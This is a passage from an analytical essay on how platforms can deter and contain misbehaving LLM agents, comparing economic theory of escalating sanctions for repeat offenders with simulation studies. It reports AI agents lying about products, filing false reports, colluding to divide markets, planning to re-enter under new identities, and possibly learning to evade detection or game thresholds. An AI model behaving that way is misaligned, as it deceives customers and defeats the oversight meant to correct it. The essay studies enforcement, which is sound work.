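The scores measure only containment. The judge looked for violations in every round, so the data to test deterrence may already exist. One could compare how often bad agents of the same kind commit violations under each mechanism and with no mechanism, counting only the rounds before their removal. If EscRepVote deterred false reports, bad agents should file fewer of them as the run goes on.

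Yang and colleagues tested deterrence in their simulated marketplace. One group of sellers lost reputation and sales when buyers complained, while another lost nothing. Both groups received the same neutral note at the same moments, so that any difference would come from the penalty. The penalty made almost no difference to their honesty. Sellers became more honest only when a drop in their rating triggered a different note asking them to reconsider whatever might have hurt their reputation and sales. With that note kept in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 for the other two. Without the memory, sellers went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

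The note didn't mention honesty. It seems the models could respond to the incentive but didn't connect lost sales with their own lies until something prompted them to look for a cause. Becker's condition for deterrence assumes that agents make this connection.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) found something similar in a game where 12 agents, in groups of four, decide how much to pay into a shared fund. After each round, the agents rate their group's members, and a bad rating weakens the tie between two agents four times as much as a good rating of the same size strengthens it. Agents with weak ties are less likely to start the next groups. This asymmetric penalty on general conduct identified agents that contributed less than their groupmates, but its estimated effect on their next contribution was only 0.07, barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.39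 for letting the group talk first.

When Muralidharan and colleagues added partner selection on its own, average contributions rose in at least two of the four model families. All four models were small or old (GPT-4o-mini and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters), so stronger agents may respond more to their reputations.

### How far the results carry over

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication, although Ye and Steinhardt have released their code and data. Muralidharan and colleagues cite the work but don't test its mechanisms. In one version of their abstract, Ye and Steinhardt call norm enforcement mechanisms "scalable levers" for shaping agents' behaviour, but in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning they call them "promising levers". "Promising" is the better word because no simulation had more than 64 agents.

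The comparison of the five mechanisms also used only one model family, Qwen. Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-OSS to confirm that finetuned agents abuse reports, but only under Naive. Both models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. A more capable agent could space out its false reports, recruit others, or write accusations designed to fool the verifier. More capable honest agents would probably also make fewer mistakes, which would especially help Backfire.

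The results also depend on the small verifier, which no adversary attacked in the simulations. With a perfect verifier, Checked, RepVote and EscRepVote would never remove a compliant agent. A reliability score helps compliant agents by giving a fallible verifier fewer chances to convict them wrongly, so its accuracy benefit should shrink as small verifiers improve. It would still reduce the amount of verification needed. If an adversary learned to fool the verifier, ignoring agents with bad records would become more valuable.

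Half the agents in every simulation were bad, which is a high proportion. If only 5% of agents on a platform broke the norms and the mechanism was still 2.76 times as likely to remove a violator as a compliant agent, it would remove about seven compliant agents for every violator. The ratio would probably improve, since fewer bad agents would file fewer false reports, but honest mistakes and verifier errors would remain. Real agents also don't divide neatly into good and bad. An agent that follows the norms until it falls behind its competitors would be harder to judge from its record.

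Finally, the populations were fixed, so removed agents never returned under a new name, as they might on an open platform. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed language-model sellers for intentions to exploit reputation systems, and found an intention to re-enter under a new identity at a rate of about 63%. If owners acted on such plans, a true positive rate would include removed violators that had since returned to the platform.

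## Why a second offence might deserve a heavier sanction

EscRepVote penalises an agent's second false report more heavily than its first, much as most legal systems treat a second theft or a second breach of environmental law. Economists have struggled to explain this practice. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, calls escalating sanctions "still a puzzle" for the theory of law enforcement. Under his assumptions, the best policy is a heavy sanction for the first offence and none for the second. Whether a second offence should carry a heavier sanction depends mostly on how much offenders can lose and how often the enforcer punishes people by mistake.

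### The cheapest deterrent

Becker (1968) asked how an enforcer should choose p and F, the probability and size of the sanction, so as to minimise the total loss to society. With some of his letters changed, that loss is

L = D + C + s × p × F × O.

O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the sanctions, where s is the cost to society per unit of sanction. A fine only moves money from one person to another, so s is about zero. For prison, s is above 1, because the prisoner loses income and freedom and other people pay for the guards.

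Raising p takes more police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Risk-neutral offenders, who care only about the average outcome, respond only to the product p × F, so the enforcer can cut p, raise F to compensate, and get the same deterrence for less money. Suppose an offence brings a gain of 10 and anyone who would only break even complies. Catching one offence in three and fining 30 is just enough to deter it, and so is catching one in 100 and fining 1,000. If the enforcer inspects acts at random, the first policy takes 1,000 inspections for every 3,000 acts and the second takes 30. Becker concludes that for risk-neutral offenders the loss is smallest when p is arbitrarily close to zero.

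He notes, however, that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high. The studies he cites also found that crime responds more to p than to F. This suggests that offenders like risk, in which case p shouldn't be close to zero.

Nothing in Becker's model makes the penalty heavier for a second offence than for the first. A fine that deters the first offence also deters the second, because the gain from offending and the odds of punishment are the same. Becker mentions "previous offense history" as one way people differ, but replaces all these differences with averages to keep the model simple.

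Becker's analysis contains one possible reason for leniency toward first offenders. When sanctions are costly to society, he recommends lighter ones for groups that respond less to them, such as people who act on impulse. If most first offences were lapses, the threat of punishment would have had little effect on the offenders, and an enforcer that uses prison would do better to punish them lightly. But the argument doesn't work for fines, because with s at zero, responsiveness drops out of Becker's formula for the best sanction.

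### What a record reveals

A second offence can help the enforcer distinguish deliberate offenders from accidental ones. Suppose one agent in 20 breaks a norm on purpose every round, and the other 19 each break it by accident in 5% of rounds. The platform is equally likely to catch either kind of violation. When it catches an agent once, there is a 51% chance that the agent is a deliberate offender, and this rises to 95% if it catches the same agent again in the next round. A platform that removed agents after one offence would remove almost as many accidental offenders as deliberate ones, while one that waited for the second would seldom remove an accidental offender.

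A similar argument, based on deterrence rather than containment, starts from the fact that the government can't see how much an offender gains illicitly. Emons attributes it to Polinsky and Rubinfeld. Somebody who offends again despite an expected fine of 10 probably gains more than 10, so stopping them will take a larger fine. Emons notes that escalation is best in this model only for certain parameter values. Miceli's *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (2013) also starts from uncertainty about offenders' gains, and derives conditions under which escalating penalties are the cheapest policy and the enforcer has no reason to abandon them once an offence has occurred.

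Both arguments apply only if offenders differ. If every agent gains the same from an offence and has accidents at the same rate, a record shows only who was unlucky enough to get caught.

### Sparing agents that did nothing wrong

An enforcer that sometimes convicts the innocent has another reason to escalate. *Punishing repeat offenders more severely* (Chu, Hu and Huang, 2000) treats wrongful convictions as a harm to society. In Emons's summary, the government can lower the first sanction and raise the second slightly without losing deterrence. Innocent people are then punished less, because the same innocent person is rarely convicted twice.

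In a two-period example, an agent can offend once per period, gaining 10 each time. The enforcer catches one offence in three and has a 5% chance of wrongly convicting a compliant agent in each period.

- An agent that offends in both periods has a 56% chance of at least one conviction and an 11% chance of two. The first is five times as likely as the second.
- An agent that complies in both periods has a 9.75% chance of at least one conviction and a 0.25% chance of two. The first is 39 times as likely as the second.

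With a fine of 30 for every conviction, the offender pays 20 on average and the compliant agent pays 3. If the first fine is lowered to 25 and the second raised to 55, the offender still pays 20 on average, but the compliant agent pays about 2.6, or 14% less.

However, escalation lowers the expected fines for a single offence. An agent that offends in only one of the two periods adds 8.5 to its expected fines under the flat schedule, but only 7.5 under the escalating one. That is a good reason to keep the increase small, as Chu and colleagues do. Rubinstein's test, which tolerates offences up to the rate that accidents would explain, also relies on the idea that repeated accidents are unlikely.

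The argument fits false reports well, since honest agents and small verifiers both make mistakes. But it supports leniency towards a first offence as well as severity towards later ones. EscRepVote is not lenient towards a first offence, because its starting penalty is already harsh and escalates from there.

### Rewarding a clean record

Even if no offences are accidental, basing later sanctions on an offender's record can help deter first offences. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, point out that a person considering a first offence risks both the immediate sanction and, because they would then have a record, a higher sanction for any later offence.

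Suppose the enforcer can fine an agent at most 30 for each offence and catches 30% of offences rather than a third. The expected fine is 9, less than the gain of 10, so the agent offends in both periods and nets 1 on average each time. The enforcer now halves the fine to 15 for agents whose first conviction comes in the second period. An agent that reaches that period with a clean record can expect to net 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 from an offence, while an agent with a record can still expect only 1.

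In the first period, an offence still nets the agent 1 immediately, but it also brings a 30% chance of losing 4.5 later, an average loss of 1.35. The agent therefore waits and commits one offence instead of two, even though the enforcer catches no larger share of offences.

No agent's fine goes up in this scheme. An agent caught in both periods pays 30 each time, and only agents with a clean record from the first period get leniency. Emons makes a similar point about Polinsky and Shavell's model, where the maximum sanction can apply to young first offenders as well as old repeat offenders, and only old first offenders get a reduction. Such a scheme is better described as a reward for a clean record than as an escalating penalty. It also requires the enforcer to know each agent's age as well as its record.

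The scheme is a second-best option because it does not prevent offences in the second period. An enforcer that could raise its catch rate from 30% to one third would prevent all of them with a flat fine of 30, so the scheme is useful only when better detection is too expensive or impossible.

### Inspecting repeat offenders more closely

An enforcer that can't raise its fines can still inspect some agents more often than others. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, developed this idea to explain a puzzle in American environmental regulation. As *Regulatory dealing* describes it, firms comply a significant part of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying.

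Harrington's model divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and firms move between the groups according to their inspection results. The version below uses the same fine of 30 in both groups to show the effect of inspection alone. Agents in the ordinary group face a 20% chance of inspection each round, and those in the watched group face a 30% chance. An agent caught breaking the rule in the ordinary group moves to the watched group, and returns once an inspection there finds it compliant.

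A violation nets 10 − 6 = 4 in the ordinary group and 10 − 9 = 1 in the watched group. If nothing else mattered, the agent would break the rule in both. But a watched agent that complies has a 30% chance of returning to the group where violations pay better. Let V be the value of being in the ordinary group rather than the watched one. For a very patient agent that complies only while watched, V settles where a round in either group is worth the same once the chance of moving is included:

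4 − 0.2 × V = 0.3 × V,

so V = 8. Complying in the watched group is therefore worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 a round, compared with 1 for a violation, and the agent complies.

Over time the agent spends 60% of its rounds in the ordinary group and 40% in the watched one, and the enforcer inspects it in 24% of rounds. If the enforcer inspected every agent at that rate, the expected fine would be 7.2 and no agent would comply. With two groups, the same number of inspections produces compliance in 40% of rounds.

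Even with this leverage, the agent breaks the rule in the other 60%. A regulator might accept that for minor pollution, but it would be a poor way to handle serious harm. The incentive also works only because the enforcer tolerates a lot of rule-breaking in the ordinary group. An agent that gained nothing by returning there would have no reason to comply while watched.

Raymond (1999) points out that Harrington's result also depends on all firms being identical and having known compliance costs, and shows that it may not hold when the enforcer is uncertain about those costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for the same facts, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others.

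Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in the laboratory. Participants moved between two inspection groups according to their record. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of people who reason imperfectly could explain the difference. In the example above, such people would sometimes comply in the ordinary group and sometimes cheat in the watched one.

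Inspecting repeat offenders more closely also weakens the case for fining them more heavily, because a smaller fine is enough to deter someone who is more likely to be caught. Emons reports that Dana used this reasoning to argue that sanctions should fall with repetition, because he thought enforcers were more likely to catch people who already have a record. If offenders instead get better at avoiding detection with practice, a heavier fine is needed to deter them. A platform could find out which is true of its own agents by hiding some known violations among the posts it checks, or by auditing a sample thoroughly.

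### When the first offence should cost more

Emons leaves out most of the features that make escalation attractive. In his model, all agents are alike, nobody offends by accident, and the probability of detection is the same for first and second offences. Each agent can offend in two periods. The government can see whether an offence is an agent's first or second, but it doesn't know which period the agent is in. It wants to prevent every offence with the lowest possible probability of detection, because catching offenders is costly.

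Emons also assumes that an agent has a fixed amount of wealth, W, to cover both fines. The agent spends any income as it arrives, so the government can take at most W in total. Raising the second fine therefore means lowering the first by the same amount.

Let W be 60 and the gain from each offence 10. The table shows the share of offences the enforcer has to catch under four ways of splitting the 60 between the two fines. The last column shows what an agent that always complies would pay on average if the enforcer wrongly convicted it 5% of the time in each period. (Emons's model has no wrongful convictions, and the catch rates ignore them.)

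| First fine | Second fine | Share of offences to catch | Average paid by a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 2.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 28% | 4.0 |
| 60 | 0 | 20% | 5.9 |

With fines of 20 and 40, an agent that plans to offend only once never faces the second fine. The first has to deter it alone, so the enforcer must catch half of all offences. Moving money from the second fine to the first lowers the catch rate until the second fine is zero. The general formula for the lowest catch rate is

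p = g / (W − g),

where g is the gain, which gives 10/50, or 20%, in this case.

A free second offence doesn't ruin deterrence, because an agent gets it only after a conviction that takes everything it has. Offending in the first period brings a gain of 10 and an expected fine of 12, for a net loss of 2. The 20% chance of a conviction that makes the next offence free adds an expected gain of 2, so the agent gains nothing overall by starting. An agent that escapes conviction the first time still faces the full fine of 60 for its next offence, so it has no reason to offend again.

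An agent can pay the second fine only after it has paid the first, so the first is more likely to be collected. If the agent's wealth is limited, the government does best to take all of it with the first fine. Emons thinks the effect should also apply to non-monetary sanctions.

Removal after the first conviction, which Ye and Steinhardt use for agents that break the norms, is close to this extreme. It takes all an agent's future rewards at once, so there is nothing left to take for a second offence. It also avoids the main weakness of Emons's scheme, which he acknowledges. Any agents that gain too much from offending to be deterred by the first fine will keep offending after their first conviction, because they have nothing left to lose. A removed agent can't reoffend unless it returns under another name.

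### Which assumption reverses the answer

Emons says the shared budget distinguishes his model from Polinsky and Shavell's. Polinsky and Shavell limit the sanction in each period separately, as if the agent earned a new income every period and couldn't save it. A heavier second fine then doesn't reduce what the enforcer can charge for the first offence. With a limit of 30 per period, the enforcer can't add the second period's 30 to the first fine, and its best option in the example is usually to charge 30 both times.

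For a platform, it therefore matters whether an agent has one fixed amount to lose or a stream of future earnings. If the owner paid a single deposit when the agent joined, a light first sanction leaves part of that deposit unused, when the threat of losing it might have deterred the offence. If the agent earns something every round and the platform can fine those earnings, the platform can punish each offence as it occurs. Neither case alone makes escalation the best policy, but the second removes the main argument against it.

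The result for fixed wealth holds in some extensions. Motchenkova (2014), in *Cost minimizing sequential punishment policies for repeat offenders*, finds that sanctions should also fall over many periods if offenders are identical and the government observes their gains perfectly and commits to its policy from the start. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, drops the commitment assumption and finds that a revenue-seeking government would keep to the falling schedule after a first crime if the gain and harm from the crime are not too large. Otherwise equal sanctions are best, so sanctions do not rise in either case.

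Accidents can reverse the result. As the last column of the table shows, the schedule that needs the fewest inspections penalises compliant agents almost three times as heavily as the escalating one. It also leaves an agent with nothing to lose after a wrongful conviction. Emons adds accidental offences to his model in *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* and finds that sanctions should still fall with repetition if the gain from an offence is small, but should rise if it is large. Rising sanctions work in this model by making honesty more attractive, since an honest agent that has one accident receives a smaller sanction, and not by making a life of crime less attractive.

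*Sanctions for repeat offenders* studies a similar model with accidents and limited wealth, and finds that sanctions may stay constant, rise or fall depending on the individuals' wealth. So there is no general economic case for escalation. The arguments from accidents and hidden types seem the most relevant to a platform, because its verifier makes mistakes and its agents have different owners. But they justify a light sanction for a first offence only when that offence is weak evidence of bad intent. Posting an advertisement with a forged safety certificate is already strong evidence, so a second forgery would add little to what the platform knows.

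### Evidence from people

Ostrom's graduated sanctions are the best-known evidence for escalation. In 1990 she listed them among the features shared by the long-lasting communities she studied.

These cases are observational, since Ostrom didn't assign sanctions to communities. Neighbours who trust each other may be both better at sharing a pasture and more willing to forgive a first offence, so trust could explain the success as well as the mild sanctions. Members of a small community can also often see what the others take. If they catch nine offences in ten, a fine of about 11 is enough to deter a gain of 10, so they can start low. A platform that catches one in five can't expect the same result from a low first fine.

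Experiments avoid the first problem by controlling which sanctions people face. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, had people play a game in which they shared a resource that could run out. Participants could sanction each other with either graduated sanctions, which depend on how often the offender has broken the rules before, or strict ones. The experimenters imposed the type of sanction in some conditions and let participants choose it in others. This design separates the effect of the sanction from any extra legitimacy it might gain because the group chose it.

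In a laboratory game, graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term. There was only partial evidence that chosen sanctions work better than imposed ones. The results support Ostrom's view in the setting closest to hers, though the game can't reproduce relationships that last for generations.

By contrast, *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, by Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which, as predicted, falling fines reduced risky behaviour more than rising ones. The experiment was designed to test a model of the kind that Emons, a co-author, had worked on.

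The two results may be compatible, because the participants had different tasks. Anderson and colleagues tested how people respond to a two-stage schedule of fines. The participants in van Klingeren and Buskens's game also had to keep cooperating with the people who sanctioned them, and a harsh response to one mistake might damage that cooperation. Emons suggests that explaining rising sanctions may require ideas of fairness and justice. If fairness makes graduated sanctions work among people, it's unclear whether they would have the same effect on software agents.

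Escalation also can't deter people who don't know about it. *Learning by doing* studies a legal reform that imposed heavier sentences on people who committed a crime similar to an earlier one. The number of crimes did not change around the time of the reform, possibly because few potential offenders had heard of it. The study focuses on people who had the new law explained to them by the judge when they were sentenced under it, and compares later crimes that carried heavier sentences under the reform with crimes that didn't. Ye and Steinhardt told their agents nothing about penalties for false reports, so those agents had less information than those offenders.

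## Which sanctions work on software agents

Most of the evidence on repeat offenders concerns fines and prison, but a platform can penalize a software agent in many other ways, such as ignoring its votes, slowing it down, revoking its tools or shutting it out. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides sanctions for AI agents into penalties on reward or reputation, limits on what an agent can do, and limits on where it can take part. The table splits these further by what the agent loses, and adds deposits.

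| What the agent loses | Example | Can it deter? | Can it contain? | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A fine on its earnings | Yes | Barely | Easy, by a refund |
| Influence over decisions | Its reports or votes count for less | Weakly | Only false reports and bad votes | The platform can restore the weight, but past decisions stand |
| Speed or visibility | A cap on posts per hour | Yes, if it costs sales | Partly | The platform can lift the cap, but lost sales stay lost |
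| Tools and permissions | No private messages | Yes, if the tool is valuable | Yes, for offences that need the tool | The platform can return the tool, but interrupted work may be lost |
| Access | A suspension or ban | Yes | Yes, until the agent returns under another name | The platform can readmit the agent, but its customers may have gone |
| A deposit | It forfeits its stake | Yes, up to the size of the stake | Only if it must pay again to stay | Easy, if the platform still holds the money |

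The entries on deterrence assume that somebody who can change the agent's behaviour knows about the sanction and minds it.

RepVote and EscRepVote take influence away from agents that file false reports, but those agents can still post deceptive advertisements. Ye and Steinhardt leave throttling and temporary suspension to future work.

A rate limit works better against careless agents than against deliberate ones. Suppose an agent posts 100 advertisements a day, five of them deceptive, and the platform limits it to ten a day. If it cuts back evenly, it will post one deceptive advertisement every two days, but an agent that is deceiving people deliberately can drop honest posts and keep all five deceptive ones.

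Taking away a tool can be more precise. Idowu and colleagues suggest cutting off an agent's access to communication channels, shared memory or particular software. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, for example, a platform could have blocked the private messages that proposed secret overfishing and still let the senders fish.

Fines are the easiest sanction to undo, since the platform can pay the money back with interest. A wrongful suspension is harder to undo because rivals have already collected the votes the suspended agent would have received. If 16 agents evenly share 64 votes each round, an agent suspended for three rounds loses 12 votes. A platform with an unreliable verifier should therefore start with fines where it can and save bans for cases it has checked carefully. An agent that may be emptying people's accounts is an exception, because waiting would probably do more harm than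 a mistaken suspension.

### From a warning to a ban

*Deliberative Curation* arranges several of these sanctions in a ladder, following Ostrom. Its protocol counts each agent's violations over a window of 50 rounds. Coordinated misconduct and abuse of the system weigh more than bad content. As the violations add up, the agent moves through four steps:

1. A warning takes nothing away. It works only if the agent or its operator, the person or company that runs it, reads it and responds.
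2. Rate limiting makes the agent slower. Posting costs an agent almost nothing, so the limit adds a cost in time.
3. Suspension removes privileges. Agents in this protocol earn the right to review other agents' work and, later, to dispute it, so the platform can withdraw those rights separately.
4. A ban removes the agent.

If an agent's errors look random, such as malformed or duplicate posts, the platform treats it as broken and quarantines it. Its votes then count for less, and its posts wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine doesn't move the agent up the penalty ladder, but the ordinary sanctions apply if the operator doesn't repair it within a set time. An adversary could probably exploit this by mixing random errors with deliberate ones, though the deadline would limit its gain.

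*Deliberative Curation* argues that the 50-round window protects honest agents because scattered errors are unlikely to add up to a serious sanction within it. This seems backwards, because a longer window counts more errors. If an agent makes an error in 5% of rounds and three errors bring a warning, it has a 46% chance of making at least three errors in 50 rounds, but only about 1% in ten. The longer window protects honest agents only if the thresholds are high enough.

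The simulation doesn't help to set those thresholds. It ran 100 scripted agents for 500 rounds, 30 times in each of two scenarios. No agent ever reached the lowest step, and switching the sanctions off changed nothing. Yet the results list 3.3% of honest and broken agents in one scenario, and 6.8% in the other, as having received a second-level sanction or worse. The same percentages appear for the runs with sanctions off, so they can't be measuring sanctions.

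### Deterring an agent with no memory

Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent warned in one round may have no record of it in the next. *Deliberative Curation* concludes that a platform can't rely on deterrence alone. In its protocol, the platform's own software enforces each limit, so the limit works whether or not the agent is aware of it.

An agent without memory could still be deterred by instructions that state the norm, the odds of detection and the sanction, just as a driver who has never had a speeding fine may slow down near a camera. But it can't respond to an escalating penalty without a record, because it doesn't know whether its next offence would be its first or its fifth. The protocol lets agents look up their standing and holds them responsible for doing so, but an agent that has forgotten its warning may have no reason to look. It would be safer to put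 the record into the agent's prompt every round.

The operator does remember past sanctions. At the higher steps of the ladder, the platform notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it. An operator with many agents also learns the odds of detection much faster than any one agent could. If 1,000 agents each offend once and the platform catches one in five, their operator sees about 200 sanctions. But losing one agent in 1,000 may not give the operator enough reason to act. A fine billed to the operator, or a rate limit shared by all its agents, would be harder to ignore.

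Penalties can also shape what software agents learn during training. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Without intervention, the programs learned to collude. The researchers then changed the learning rule to penalize a program whenever its price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell toward zero as the penalty grew.

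*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for language models. A developer could train a model to imitate agents that complied with a platform's norms, or to maximise profit after penalties. The paper doesn't test this. A platform usually doesn't control the training of the agents that use it, so the penalty would have to reach the developer. Training on penalties might also teach a model to avoid detection, since the platform can penalise only the offences it catches.

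### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions on language models without training them further. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sell the same two products. In their example, one firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50.

Lin and colleagues had found that language models in such a market tend to divide it, with each firm taking over one product, even though nobody tells them to and they can't talk to each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure this division by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. If one firm makes 80 units of a product and the other makes 5, concentration is 0.89. Specialisation is the standard deviation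 of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. A firm that makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other has a specialisation of 0.88.

They compare both measures with the values expected if each firm responded as well as it could to the other's output. They use the excess to assign each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair had 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no governance. In the second, every prompt contained written rules against collusion, but nobody enforced them. In the third, a program checked the market each round and imposed sanctions.

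| | No governance | Written rules | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.100 | 3.022 | 1.822 |
| Runs in the severe tier | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The mean collusion tier was lowest with enforced sanctions in all six pairings. When GPT-5 Mini played against itself, written rules made collusion worse, raising the mean tier from 2.93 to 3.60.

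The sanctions escalate from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort to suspension. Two rounds of recovery earn the firm a credit, which lowers the fine by one level.

Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit by a fifth, which is roughly the gap between the ungoverned and sanctioned markets. A fine of 35% then makes collusion unprofitable if the program catches it at least 48% of the time. The required detection rate falls to 22% with a 75% fine and 17% with a 100% fine. Escalation therefore lets the program deter a repeat offender even if it misses most offences. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no comparison with a flat fine, so the results don't show whether escalation made any difference.

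### Did the firms respond to the fines?

The fall in the collusion tier reflects what the firms chose to do. The program overrode a firm's production plan only when the firm was suspended and had to produce nothing. The 90 runs had only 12 suspensions, compared with 303 warnings and 427 fines, and a suspension would tend to raise concentration by leaving the market to the other firm. The experiment is therefore better evidence of changed behaviour than Ye and Steinhardt's, whose main measure counts removals.

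The cause of the change in the firms' behaviour is harder to identify. Every round, each firm received a notice with its status, its penalties and instructions for recovery, including advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would lower its collusion tier even if the fines had no effect on it.

The written rules also forbade firms to divide the market and had almost no effect, so a general prohibition probably isn't enough. The notices were more specific, telling a firm that it was under review and how to get out of trouble. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, penalties alone barely changed sellers' honesty, while a note asking them to reconsider their behaviour changed it a lot. The obvious next experiment would give some firms the same notices without fines, and others the fines without the advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report either condition.

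The threat of sanctions was seldom enough on its own, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action. These included at least 34 of the 43 runs that ended in tier 1, the mildest tier that occurred. Early sanctions may have corrected those firms' behavior, or the program may sometimes have punished ordinary competition. Counting how often it sanctions firms known to be competing would help tell these explanations apart.

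The collusion tier also misses one kind of collusion. If two firms shared both products evenly but together produced only as much as a monopolist, they would score 0 while their customers paid monopoly prices. The program checks for firms whose output stays suspiciously similar, but this doesn't affect the tier. Profits did fall by 16%, which suggests more competition, though the fines account for some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

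### When other agents do the punishing

In the Cournot market, a central program imposed the sanctions. Agents could also punish each other, as people do in public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites Fehr and Gächter (2000), who showed that punishment by other players sustains cooperation among humans, and Gürerk and colleagues (2006), who showed that people choose to move to groups that allow sanctions.

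In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues ran Gürerk's game with seven copies of the same language model. In each of 15 rounds, each agent joins a group with or without sanctions and contributes up to 20 tokens. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares them equally within the group. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

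| Players | Mean contribution | Punishments per reward | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

People cooperated and punished a lot, while Llama and GPT-4o cooperated but hardly punished. Among the models in the table, o3-mini punished the most, which lowered its agents' earnings. If no agent contributes or sanctions, each gets 40 tokens a round. With o3-mini's contributions, the average would have been 47.5 without punishment, but the agents ended up with 37.0. Each token spent on punishment destroys four tokens in total, one from the punisher and three from the target, so these agents must have spent about 2.6 tokens each per round punishing each other.

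The experiment mostly shows which models are willing to punish. The averages don't show whether an agent contributes more after being punished. Agents also got new identifiers every round, so they couldn't track a particular free-rider or build up a record. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Some models may hardly respond to what other players do. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play a similar game for ten rounds. Human contributions decline over the rounds, but the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose. The agents kept contributing even in the last round, when a selfish player has nothing to lose by stopping. An agent that doesn't adjust to what happens around it is unlikely to adjust to sanctions either.

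However, Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for other models. He cites a study by Affonso of 25 models, which did stop cooperating in the last round.

Muralidharan and colleagues found that bad ratings had almost no effect on an agent's next contribution. Together with the preceding evidence, this gives only weak support for leaving punishment to other agents. The Cournot firms received a clear statement of what they had done wrong and how to recover, which agents in these games mostly lacked. Such a statement may matter more than who imposes the sanction.

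### Exclusion by gossip

Agents can also punish an offender by refusing to deal with it and telling others to do the same. In *Friends No More*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer simulated this in a network of 100 agents with no central platform. An agent finds a partner by asking its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The two then play a prisoner's dilemma in which the norm is to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

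Some of the agents always cooperate and some always defect. The rest, called enforcers, cooperate but block any agent that defects against them. An enforcer also reports the defector to the agents along the path that led to it, and any enforcers among them block the defector too. A blocked agent can't play with those enforcers or reach anyone else through them.

Agents suffered fewer violations over 1,000 rounds when there were more enforcers, though the enforcers couldn't always exclude a violator completely. Exclusion worked best when the network was a tree, probably because a tree has only one path between any two agents, so a single enforcer can cut it. In random and small-world networks, which have more paths, it helped if enforcers also hid blocked violators from agents looking for a partner.

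The simulation shows only containment. It can't show whether the threat of exclusion would deter anyone, because its violators defect every time, whatever happens to them. Its enforcers also never lie, and they lose nothing by blocking. Competing agents could easily use gossip to get rid of a rival, since no verifier checks it. A mistake would also be hard to correct, because enforcers never unblock anyone and a wrongly excluded agent would have to persuade each of them separately. A platform could reduce both problems by letting agents share only accusations that a verifier has upheld, and by making those accusations expire.

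### Breaking a norm on principle

The violations discussed so far have all been either accidents or attempts to gain something. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents sometimes ought to break a norm, and that a platform's response should depend on why they did it.

| Kind of violation | Example | What the agent offers | Response |
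|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | No valid justification | Sanction it and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help | A justification | Record the breach, but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that promote breast cancer checks | A public argument for changing the norm | Sanction it and log a call for reform |
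| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off being able to afford the fines | Nothing | Sanction it and ignore it when considering reforms |
| Unintentional | An agent didn't know that a norm applied | An excuse | Respond mildly and make the norm clearer |

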